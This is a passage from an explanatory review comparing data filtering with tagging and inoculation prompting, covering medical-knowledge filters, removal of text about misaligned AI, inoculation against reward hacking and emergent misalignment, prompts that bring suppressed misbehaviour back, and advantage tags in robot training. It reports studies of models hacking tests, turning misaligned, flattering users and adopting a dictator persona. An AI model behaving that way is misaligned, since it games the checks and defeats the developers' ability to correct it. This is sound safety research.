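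The largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. After filtering, they scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no substantial loss in other subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. The methods differed more when the models wrote answers to common health questions. Document filtering made the answers somewhat worse, while token filtering made them about ten times less correct according to the paper's text and up to twenty times according to a figure caption. Some of the answers after token filtering were fluent but false, and others repeated the same word over and over.

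Rathi and Radford then measured how much medical text a filtered model had to train on before it could predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on medical text toward a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as much text as RMU, loss masking 3 times and removal 13 times.

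The advantage of document filtering over post-training is much smaller here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different unlearning methods, and one measured recovery by how well the model predicted text, the other by how well it answered questions. As the models grew, overcoming the filters also took a smaller fraction of the pretraining compute, although RMU weakened faster. Filtering was the more durable defense in both studies, but the factor of ten may not carry over to other subjects or larger models.

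### Mistakes in the labels

Token filtering needs a label for every token, which people could not write by hand. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 features related to medicine. They labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labeled medical. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of only the last word.

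They then trained a small classifier to imitate these labels, since running the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have cost too much. The classifier disagreed with the original labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much such mistakes matter, they flipped some of its decisions at random. If r is the share flipped, the new error rate is

$$0.11\,(1 - r) + 0.89\,r$$

Flipping 5% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases like this made filtering considerably less effective, but further errors did less harm once the labels were bad.

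A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text and a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what remains. Rathi and Radford found that this worked better with larger models, although the most aggressive filters lowered ability on everything. They therefore describe filtering as robust to noisy labels, but it would be more accurate to say that a developer can make up for bad labels by using more computing power.

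The labels also don't have to be very precise. Rathi and Radford's token classifier filtered only slightly less well when they trained it on labels for whole sentences or documents. This matters for subjects that lack a convenient set of features.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model that knows nothing about medicine should still decline medical questions rather than invent an answer. The refusal training that Rathi and Radford gave their models worked best after token removal and worst after document filtering.

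The method is too coarse when a developer removes two subjects and wants the model to behave differently on each. The models had trouble telling unfamiliar medical fields apart, so it would be hard to get them to refuse questions about one and send users to a doctor for the other.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a company hosting its own models release a filtered version to the public and one with the full knowledge to trusted users. The company would not need to pretrain twice, because it could train the removed material back into the filtered model at a reasonable cost. An attacker would still find this expensive. Two models would serve the purpose that a "restricted" tag might serve in one, but the public version would not contain the restricted knowledge.

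### Knowledge and behavior

These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones from SafeLM and the 4chan experiment, which favored keeping some harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* tested several SafeLM models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. It proposes that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities, general tendencies such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request.

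The reasoning is that a technical fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model trained without them can't easily reconstruct it. A model needs no special information to be rude, because it can put an insult together from ordinary words. It can also try to help with a harmful request even if it doesn't know how.

The researchers present this as speculation, and it needs qualifying. Knowledge is a good target for filtering only if the rest of the corpus doesn't imply it. In Li, Tang and colleagues' artificial world of drugs, the remaining data did imply the filtered knowledge. A filter also can't stop someone from supplying the missing examples later, which is also a problem when users fine-tune image generators.

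### Stories about misbehaving AI

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher writing as TurnTrout (2025), argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a model to predict essays about powerful AI systems with bad goals may make it more likely to adopt such goals. Turner called for a dataset to measure the effect, small experiments to compare remedies, and then large ones at an AI company.

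*Alignment Pretraining* studied the question with the same architecture and much of the same data as *Deep Ignorance*. For the filtered model, the researchers removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. Their word list flagged any document that mentioned a leading AI company, a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, or a technical term such as "large language model". It also flagged documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative word such as "dangerous". They chose the terms to catch all 230 examples of machines in conflict with people in a labeled test set, and accepted many false positives to do so. The removed documents include a news report on a public meeting about ethics in military AI.

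Another model was trained on the unfiltered data plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful option in two-choice scenarios. The researchers wrote the positive documents around the first set of questions, but not the second.

| Training data | First set, before post-training | Second set, before post-training | First set, after post-training |
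|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Positive examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| AI text removed and positive examples added | 4% | 4% | 16% |

Removing the AI text helped, so filtering can affect behavior as well as knowledge. But adding positive examples helped far more, and their benefit survived post-training much better. Combining the two improved results by a further 2 to 5 points before post-training, but afterwards it did slightly worse than positive examples alone. With a system prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the combination did slightly better than positive examples alone (7% against 9%).

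The effect of filtering may also be smaller than it appears from the first two rows. A model that ignores the content and always picks option A scores exactly 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. The unfiltered model was the most influenced by the order, so part of its 45% may come from answering by position and not from a preference for the harmful option. Answering by position can't explain a score as low as 9%.

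Training on positive examples also worked well on the second set of questions, which makes simple memorization unlikely. Still, one language model wrote both sets in the same format, and the first set had about 2,800 positive documents per question. Long stories about virtuous AI characters had a much weaker effect. The researchers suspect that the stories devoted too many words to plot and scenery. Adding positive examples throughout training lowered average performance on seven ordinary benchmarks by about 4 points, compared with 1 point for filtering.

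*Alignment Pretraining* advises against relying on filtering out text about AI because the small extra benefit doesn't justify a complicated filter that may also discard useful data. The paper adds that a filtered model has seen few examples of an AI facing a high-stakes decision. Many of the positive documents describe the tempting option, explain why it is wrong and have the AI reject it, and a model can't learn this reasoning without such examples. A model that had read almost nothing about misaligned AI would also be a poor assistant for people who study the problem.

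The researchers make an exception for text that would help a model evade supervision, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor its reasoning. This exception fits the proposal in *Deep Ignorance*, since the aim there is to withhold facts rather than change attitudes.

The models made harmful choices at roughly the same rates after fine-tuning on more than 700 million tokens of harmless programming and multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them began to give extreme answers on unrelated subjects, and neither filtering nor positive examples prevented this. An attacker had to teach the *Deep Ignorance* models the missing subject, whereas bad financial advice was enough to bring out this broader behavior.

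### Tagging the stories instead

Tagging is easier to justify for stories about AI than for weapons information, because the developer usually wants the model to know what the stories say. Turner proposed conditional pretraining as one remedy, and a commenter on Turner's post also suggested testing it. The developer would add a special token to text about AI systems with bad goals, then omit or block that token when the model acts as an assistant. The model could then explain the plot of a film about a murderous computer without treating the computer as a description of itself.

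It is uncertain whether a tag would stop a model from acting on what it learns from the tagged text. *Alignment Pretraining* starts from the observation that models can absorb a statement in training and later act on it in a quite different setting. A model might learn from a tagged essay that AI systems deceive their developers, then apply the claim to itself even when the tag is absent. A toxicity classifier couldn't detect that kind of leakage.

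No published experiment appears to have tested Turner's version. *Alignment Pretraining* tested a special token, but attached it to good behavior. The researchers removed AI text from the corpus, added nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous character whose name was a new symbol, and then told the model that it was this character. This model chose the harmful option less often than the unfiltered model, but more often than the models trained on the targeted positive documents. Some of the improvement over the unfiltered model may come from removing the AI text.

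*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer in one respect, because it commented on harmful documents instead of removing them. But the comments covered all kinds of harmful text and included reasons as well as a verdict, so they taught the model much more than a single token would.

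## Asking for the bad behavior during fine-tuning

A tag can be an ordinary instruction instead of a special token. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to fine-tuning examples that asks for the unwanted behavior the examples contain, and leave it out when people use the model. If the answers in a dataset are rude, each training prompt asks for a rude answer. The model learns to be rude when asked, which it could mostly do already, and the training is less likely to make it rude in general.

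The method is useful when the same training example contains both good and bad behavior. Suppose every solution in a programming dataset is valid Python but returns only the value that the visible test checks for. This is reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task. Filtering out the hacks would delete the whole dataset. If the training prompts instead ask for code that passes only the visible test, the model can still learn Python from the solutions.

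Let x be the prompt, y the answer and s the added instruction. Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes log p(y | x), and inoculation prompting maximizes

$$L_{\text{inoculated}}(x, y) = \log p(y \mid s, x)$$

Inoculation prompting has the same form as conditional training with a bad tag. But *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) points out that conditional training needs a label for each example, while inoculation prompting needs only a description of the fault. Another group published the same idea under the same title, also in October 2025.

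### The first experiments

In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues began with harmless traits. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts said that the model always speaks Spanish, the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

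In GPT-4.1, the Spanish instruction also weakened the learning of capitals. This did not happen in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, although its use of capitals depended on the test prompt. After training with the Spanish instruction, Qwen wrote English in capitals 75% of the time when the test prompt told it to be helpful and concise, but 35% when the prompt left out "concise".

They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a mixture of Spanish and French answers and added an instruction to only the Spanish half. The model then reliably answered in French. Deleting the Spanish half would presumably have had the same effect, but they did not test this.

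The more serious tests concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault makes a model give harmful or extreme answers on unrelated subjects. Training on bad financial advice had this effect in *Alignment Pretraining*. Tan and colleagues produced it with insecure code, reward hacks and even odd tastes in music and art. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example nearly eliminated the misaligned answers in all three cases. The models trained on insecure code still wrote it, so a developer who wants secure code still needs better examples.

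Wichers and colleagues tested four other faults. The results below are for prompts without the instruction.

| Fault in the training data | Model | Instruction during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code passes only the visible test | Qwen 2 7B | Write code that passes only this test | Fewer hacks; two of four instructions beat the model's performance before training |
| Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always score high | Llama 3 8B | Reviews that mention ambiance score higher | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
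| The user's answer to a math problem is always right | Gemma 2B | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | Less agreement with wrong answers, usually with slightly worse math |
| Replies in an online debate are persuasive but toxic | Qwen 2 7B | Write a mean reply | Four of five instructions lowered harassment scores |

The main baseline was a model that trained on unchanged prompts and received a safety instruction only at test time. Inoculation generally did better, but it was sensitive to wording. On the math task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

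Later results on two of these faults are less encouraging. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the math task to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake, even though the training is meant to make them do so. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that, on a dataset of more realistic reward hacks, none of the instructions tried at first cleanly reduced misalignment.

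Neither founding paper includes an experiment that filters the bad examples out of a mixed dataset. The closest comparisons are models trained on clean data. Tan and colleagues' models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and Wichers and colleagues trained a reference model on clean data for each task. On the restaurant reviews, the reference model still did better than the model trained with the best instruction. For a mixture of reward hacks and correct solutions, a model trained only on the correct solutions is roughly what a perfect filter would produce, but neither group tested an imperfect filter.

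### Why the instruction needs a meaning

Suppose a model gives a hard-coded solution probability p = 0.01 after an ordinary prompt and p = 0.6 after a prompt that asks for one. The loss on that solution is −ln 0.01 = 4.6 without the instruction and −ln 0.6 = 0.5 with it. If we treat hard-coding as a single choice, training pushes the model toward it in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.40 with it. The instruction already accounts for much of the behavior, so training needs to change the model's general habits less.

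A new "bad" token would leave the probability of the bad behavior near 0.01. Korbak and colleagues' control tokens acquired their meaning during pretraining, where the model saw good and bad text with different tags. If every fine-tuning example carries the same token, the model can't learn from those examples that the bad behavior is tied to the token rather than the task.

Tan and colleagues' experiments support this. A meaningless string did not prevent emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, and neither did a placebo instruction that described a coding assistant without mentioning errors. In another experiment, they first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Alice speaks German. The prompt "You are Alice" then inoculated the model against answering in German, but it did not work without that first stage.

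Wichers and colleagues put the explanation into a formula. In simplified notation, the strength of a trait after training, measured without the instruction, is

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{before}} + k\,(T_{\text{data}} - T_{\text{asked}})$$

T_before is the trait's strength in the original model, T_asked is its strength when the instruction asks for it, and T_data is its strength in the training answers. The factor k is the share of the training effect that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose rudeness is 5 before training and 80 in the data, and k is 0.9. If the instruction raises rudeness to 70, rudeness after training is 5 + 0.9 × (80 − 70) = 14. If it raises rudeness to 90, the result is −4, so training on rude answers would make the model slightly more polite than before.

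In an online discussion of the paper *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project came to favor a similar explanation. On this view, the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a reward-hacking persona.

The formula also predicts when a useful trait will be lost. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model still learned nearly all of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly when the model was trained to predict the instruction as well as the answer.

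Instructions that brought out more of the fault before training usually worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But this can't be the whole explanation, because instructions reduced hacking in Qwen 2 after training even though none of them had made the original model hack its tests. Tan and colleagues found another exception when they trained a model on number lists that covertly transmit a liking for owls. An instruction to hate owls blocked the transmission, but one to love birds did not.

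Part of the benefit may not depend on the instruction's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that any fixed prompt can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so both good and bad traits weaken without it. They report that rephrasing the instruction from example to example sometimes recovered the good traits but often made the method much worse at suppressing bad ones. In both founding papers, irrelevant instructions had far less effect than relevant ones, so meaning clearly contributes, but how much is uncertain.

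### Giving a new token a meaning first

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tested whether a special token could replace the instruction. They trained an open base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about a new "quarantine" token. According to the documents, AI systems may misbehave where the token appears, for research purposes, and behave well everywhere else. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt.

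| Misaligned answers without the token | Risky advice | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Same label in fine-tuning, no documents about it | 49% | 41% |
| Documents about the token first | 21% | 17% |

The token alone did not help, which is consistent with Tan and colleagues' results. With the documents, it helped considerably, and the model still picked up harmless features of the data, such as answering in German. But an ordinary inoculation instruction reduced risky advice further, did about as well on other subjects, and preserved the harmless features better. The token also did not reliably help models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

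As with Korbak and colleagues' bad tag, the developer can block the model from generating the token. But prompts similar to those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the misbehavior even without the token.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

These experiments all use imitation, but Anthropic also applied the method to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers. A developer can't clean this data in advance, because the bad examples appear only when the model finds a hack that the scoring program accepts.

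*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to hack coding tasks in a production-like setting also became misaligned on other tasks. Telling the models during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. Training still rewarded hacking, so the instruction did not discourage it. MacDiarmid and colleagues think the instruction breaks an association from pretraining between cheating and being a bad character.

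Safety training on chats afterwards was less thorough. It removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried an imitation version of inoculation. They added the permission to finished episodes and fine-tuned a model on them, but the model was still misaligned, especially as an agent. The success of inoculation in reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a fixed dataset.

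According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic says it has started using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models. This shows that the company considers the method useful, but not how much it improves the released models.

The instruction can apparently be less precise in reinforcement learning. Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, notes that general instructions worked there, while the imitation experiments he worked on with Wichers needed a precise description of the hack. This is probably because a model in reinforcement learning produces its hacks in response to the instruction, so they fit it automatically. The answers in a fixed dataset weren't produced in response to the instruction, so the developer has to find one that fits them.

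### Prompts that bring the behavior back

An inoculated model has still learned the bad behavior, and something other than the original instruction may trigger it. Tan and colleagues reported that a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code could become misaligned again when told that it writes secure code. For the conference version of *Inoculation Prompting*, they changed the claim in the title from "can suppress them" to "can reduce trait expression".

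Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested it with other system prompts. Some prompts that asked the model to be honest or to seek the truth also led to misaligned answers. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, 90 of about 3,100 training examples gave the model the persona of a notorious dictator. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be him 31% of the time when a question had the same format as those examples. Training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character suppressed this in nine of ten runs. Given the instruction again, those nine models claimed to be him nearly 100% of the time, and telling them never to adopt an unexpected character often brought the persona back too. A differently worded inoculation worked much better, and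 the persona returned only for prompts very close to the one used in training.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts that brought the behavior back more strongly also produced internal activations closer to those from the training instruction. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning can produce similar activations, perhaps because it uses many of the same words.

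This kind of hidden misbehavior can occur without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chats. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, but 22.3% when the system prompt included an instruction to format answers as Python code. They found some conditional misbehavior even with 5% insecure code. A filter that misses a small share of the bad examples could therefore leave the same problem, and a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts would not notice it.

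### How far the objection applies

One reply is that Anthropic's training differs from these imitation experiments in two ways that should help. The model learns from its own answers, and it writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by training models to give obviously false answers to trivia questions. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to other questions when the original instruction was present.

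| Model and training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, answers written after reasoning, with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, only the exact instruction brought the misalignment back. But a third model, Qwen3-32B, did not benefit substantially from learning from its own answers. The benefit of reasoning is less clear than the drop from 18.4% to 3.1% suggests, because most of the drop came before the training text included any reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues add that reward hacking may be easier to inoculate against because it is less closely associated with malice than insecure code or a dictator's persona. They did not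 test reinforcement learning itself.

Inoculated models are only sometimes worse when someone asks for the bad behavior. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested, and suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong instructions cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models with 6.9 billion parameters, and some protection remained even when the instruction was present.

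Developers could also add the instruction only to examples that show the bad behavior. Asking for a reward hack before an honest solution may teach the model to ignore instructions, as a reply in *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?* acknowledges. When Wichers and colleagues added such instructions to clean data, they found no significant loss on their main tasks, but the model trained on clean debate replies became worse at following instructions. The reply suggests that rough labels for malicious examples should be easy to get. If so, developers could use the same labels to filter, and inoculation would lose part of its practical advantage.

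*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) combines the two approaches. The researchers put the instruction on examples that contain the fault and trained on a small set of clean examples under ordinary prompts. They report that this narrows the range of prompts that bring the fault back and better preserves desired traits. The clean examples give the model a contrast that is missing when every example has the same instruction. But someone first has to identify them, and a filter can mistakenly let bad answers into the clean set.

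## Failed actions in robot and software-agent training

Robots and software agents also learn by imitation, but they copy recorded actions instead of text. Each recording, called an episode, contains the agent's situations, actions and rewards. The sum of the rewards, called the return, measures how well the episode went, so the developer doesn't need a classifier to tell good examples from bad ones. Filtering here keeps only the episodes with the highest returns, while tagging labels every episode with its return.

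### Return tags against the best episodes

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trains a GPT-like model on recordings in which each action is preceded by a tag giving the total reward still to come in that recording. When the trained agent acts, the developer chooses the first tag and subtracts each reward as the agent earns it. For example, if the first tag is 100 points and the agent has earned 30, the next tag is 70.

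The comparison models learned without tags, from either all the recorded steps or the best 10%, 25% or 40%, ranked by the return of the episode each step came from. The tests used simulated robots and four Atari games. A score of 100 matches an expert controller on the robot tasks and a professional player in the games.

| Test | All steps, return tag | Best 10% | Best 25% | Best 40% | All steps, no tag |
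|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, average of eight datasets | 56.1 | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 6.6 | 16.0 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

On the simulated robots, the two methods were practically equal. Imitating only the best 10% did better on five of the eight datasets, and tagging by return did better on three. In the games, imitating only the best 10% worked much worse than tagging, and also worse than imitating everything.

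Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data. They used only 1% of the available game recordings, or 500,000 steps, so the strictest filter left 50,000. But the smallest robot datasets had about 25,000 steps before any filtering, so the number of steps can't be the whole explanation. A model that learns from screen images presumably needs more examples than one that reads the positions of a robot's joints. Tagging's lead in the games is also uneven, since plain imitation did slightly better than tagging in Qbert and the Breakout score varied widely across three training runs.

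Both methods can work with very poor data if it contains some successes. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, and the training data contained only recordings of random actions. With 1,000 episodes, the tagged model succeeded 71.8% of the time and a model trained only on successful episodes 69.9%. With 10,000, the figures were 94.6% and 95.1%. Plain imitation stayed below 2%.

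*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison with a much simpler network and added a second kind of tag, the goal. In training, the goal tag is a situation that the recorded agent reached later in the same episode, so an agent that missed its target still provides a good example of how to get where it ended up.

| Tasks | All episodes, no tag | Best episodes only | Return tag | Goal tag |
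|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, 12 datasets | 39.6 | 56.2 | 54.7 | not tested |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, 6 datasets | 16.7 | 41.4 | 25.6 | 53.5 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, 3 datasets | 51.5 | 36.7 | 1.0 | 54.0 |

Filtering beat the return tag on all three groups of tasks, and the goal tag beat filtering wherever Emmons and colleagues tried it. The goal tag had an advantage, though, because it relies on the developer's knowledge of how the task defines success, not just the score of each episode.

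The kitchen average includes two opposite results for filtering. In one dataset, every demonstration completed the whole task, and keeping only the best 10% lowered the score from 65.0 to 4.0. In another, only some did, and the same filter raised the score from 38.0 to 66.0. Keeping a fixed percentage is therefore a poor rule unless the developer knows roughly what share of the data is bad.

The return tag may have failed in the kitchen partly because the requested return was too high. Emmons and colleagues asked for 110 on the kitchen and maze tasks, apparently on a scale where an expert scores 100. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance peaks when the request is close to the best return in the data and falls sharply beyond it. The drop isn't universal, since Chen and colleagues had found that requests above the best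 recorded return worked in Seaquest. Emmons and colleagues also tuned the request for each task, which weakens this explanation.

Small changes in the requested return can also have large effects. One walking dataset mixed recordings from a mediocre controller and an expert one. Requesting a return of 100 produced about 70, while requesting 110 produced about 105. The model could imitate either controller but nothing in between, so the tag worked much like a filter that picks one group of recordings.

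### When a high return was luck

A return measures what happened after an action, which can depend on chance as well as on the action. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always gives a return of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 or −10 with equal chance. The recordings contain 500 safe choices and 500 gambles, and 250 of the gambles won.

| Method | Safe choices imitated | Gambles imitated | Average payoff of the trained agent |
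|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 500 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Return tag, asked for 10 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Keep only episodes that paid 10 | 0 | 250 | 0 |
| Keep episodes that paid 5 or more | 500 | 250 | 3.33 |
| Return tag, asked for 5 | 500 | 0 | 5 |

Every recorded reward of 10 came from a gamble, so a model asked for 10 always gambles, as does a model trained only on the episodes with that reward. Neither accounts for the gamble's losses. Both do worse than plain imitation, and more recordings would not help because the proportions would stay the same.

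Asking for 5 gives the right answer in this example, but the developer would have to know that 10 isn't reliably achievable. In other cases, no request works. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action earns a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and a bad one does so in 10%, with 0 otherwise. The recorded agent chose the good action 100 times and the bad one 900 times, so each produced 90 successes. A model asked for 1 will therefore choose the bad action half the time and average 0.5, although always choosing the good action would average 0.9. Training only on the successful episodes has the same result.

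They also prove a limit on how far a return-tagged agent can fall short of the request. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result, and α the share of recorded episodes that achieved the requested return. With unlimited data, and if the request falls by each reward earned,

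$$\text{requested return} - \text{average return} \le \varepsilon \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right) H^2$$

With one step and ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half of the recorded episodes achieved the requested return. If only 2% did, the limit rises to 0.52. Rare high returns are the riskiest to request because a larger share of them can be due to luck. If chance plays no part, ε is zero and the agent achieves the requested return.

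Common benchmarks hide the problem because their Atari games and simulated robots behave almost the same way every time. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) therefore tested tasks with real randomness in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In a gambling game where a safe action always gave a reward of 1, the return-tagged model averaged −0.02 even with the best request, because one of the two gambles also sometimes gave a reward of 1.

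To fix this, they trained a network to sort episodes into groups that reflect the agent's choices but not its luck, then tagged each episode with its group's average return. The new tag raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The maximum score in each game was 1.0.

In the example with the safe action and the gamble, all the gambles would get a tag of 0 and all the safe choices a tag of 5. Training only on the episodes with the highest group average would also lead to the correct choice. The mistake therefore comes from scoring an action by a single outcome, whether the data is then filtered or tagged.

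### Tagging robot actions as better or worse than expected

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a different score to train robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. The robots run on a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The company's training method, RECAP, tags each action with the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π*0.6*, 2025).

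The tag depends on a second, smaller network, the value function, which looks at the scene and predicts how many steps remain until the task is done. It predicts a very low value if failure looks likely. Every step costs one point, so slow work counts against the robot. With V for the predicted value and r for the reward, the advantage of an action at time t is

$$A_t = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V_{t+N} - V_t$$

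Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps to finish the task, and 50 steps later it predicts 220. The advantage is −50 − 220 + 300 = 30, so the robot is 30 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot has instead crumpled the shirt and the prediction is now 400, the advantage is −150. An action gets the positive tag if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task.

A failed episode can therefore contribute many good examples. If a robot folds a shirt well and then drops it, the early movements still get the positive tag. Korbak and colleagues' tagging of individual sentences had the same advantage over judging whole documents. With return tags, an early action's score instead depends on how that episode ended. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that, partly for this reason, training with return tags can't in general combine the good parts of two mediocre episodes, even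 with unlimited data.

The advantage also helps with the gamble, because it compares each outcome with the average. In the recordings, the average payoff before the choice is 2.5. The safe action pays 5, so its advantage is 2.5 and it gets the positive tag if the threshold is zero. The gamble pays 0 on average. If the value function estimates the payoff after the agent has gambled but before the result is known, the estimate is 0, the advantage is −2.5 and every gamble gets the negative tag. An agent given the positive tag as its instruction then always chooses the safe action.

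If the result arrives within the N steps, a winning gamble has an advantage of 7.5 and still gets the positive tag. The positive examples would then be 500 safe choices and 250 gambles, so the agent would gamble a third of the time and average 3.33. That is better than plain imitation, but luck still affects the tags. When training a robot on a particular task, Amin and colleagues set N to 50, apparently one second of movement, so only luck within that second can directly make a tag wrong. In pretraining they counted everything up to the end of the episode, which exposes the tags to much more luck, and relied on the large amount of data to average it out.

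They could also strengthen the tag when the robot acts. Because they left it off 30% of the time in training, the model can estimate the probability of an action both with and without it. The robot can then choose actions in proportion to

$$p(a) \left(\frac{p(a \mid \text{positive})}{p(a)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary tagged model. In the example where a third of the choices are gambles, β = 2 would reduce that share to a fifth. A high β can make a robot's movements too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold.

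### What the robots achieved

RECAP starts with a model trained on demonstrations. The robot attempts the task, people judge whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The developers add these attempts to the data, update the value function and retrain the model. They tag every human correction as positive because they assume experts correct the robot well.

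This more than doubled the number of espresso and varied laundry tasks the robot completed per hour, and roughly halved its failures on them. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. These gains are for the final model relative to one that had not yet learned from its own attempts, so they include the benefit of more data and human corrections as well as tagging.

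Two tests without human corrections come closer to showing what the robot learned from its own successes and failures. In one, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by about 50%. In the other, the robot at first often folded a shirt with the collar on the wrong side. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues did not train a model with the failed attempts removed. Their nearest comparison is advantage-weighted regression, which gives little weight to actions with a low advantage and which they describe as a kind of filtered imitation in practice. The method had barely helped Korbak and colleagues' language models. A model trained this way on the same T-shirt data succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than the one trained with RECAP. The advantage-weighted model had been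 pretrained without the tags, so pretraining may explain part of the difference.

Discarding failures would probably have had little effect on this task, because the robot already succeeded nearly every time before it practiced. Such a filter would have kept almost all the data, including the slow attempts. RECAP's tags separate fast movements from slow ones within successful attempts, and a filter could do the same by keeping only high-advantage actions. Nobody appears to have compared tagging and filtering with the same value function and threshold.

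### Failed attempts by language-model agents

Language-model agents search the web, run code and use other tools. Developers often fine-tune them on records of earlier attempts, called trajectories. In *Learning from failure* (2024), Renxi Wang and colleagues kept the failed trajectories and used conditional training, with an ordinary phrase in the prompt as the tag marking them as failures.

Marking a whole trajectory, like tagging a whole document, gives good and bad parts the same label. If an agent makes nine sensible searches and then misreads the last page, all ten steps get the failure mark. A careless search followed by a correct guess gets the success mark. RECAP avoids much of this problem by scoring each action, but it needs a value function that can estimate how well an unfinished task is going.

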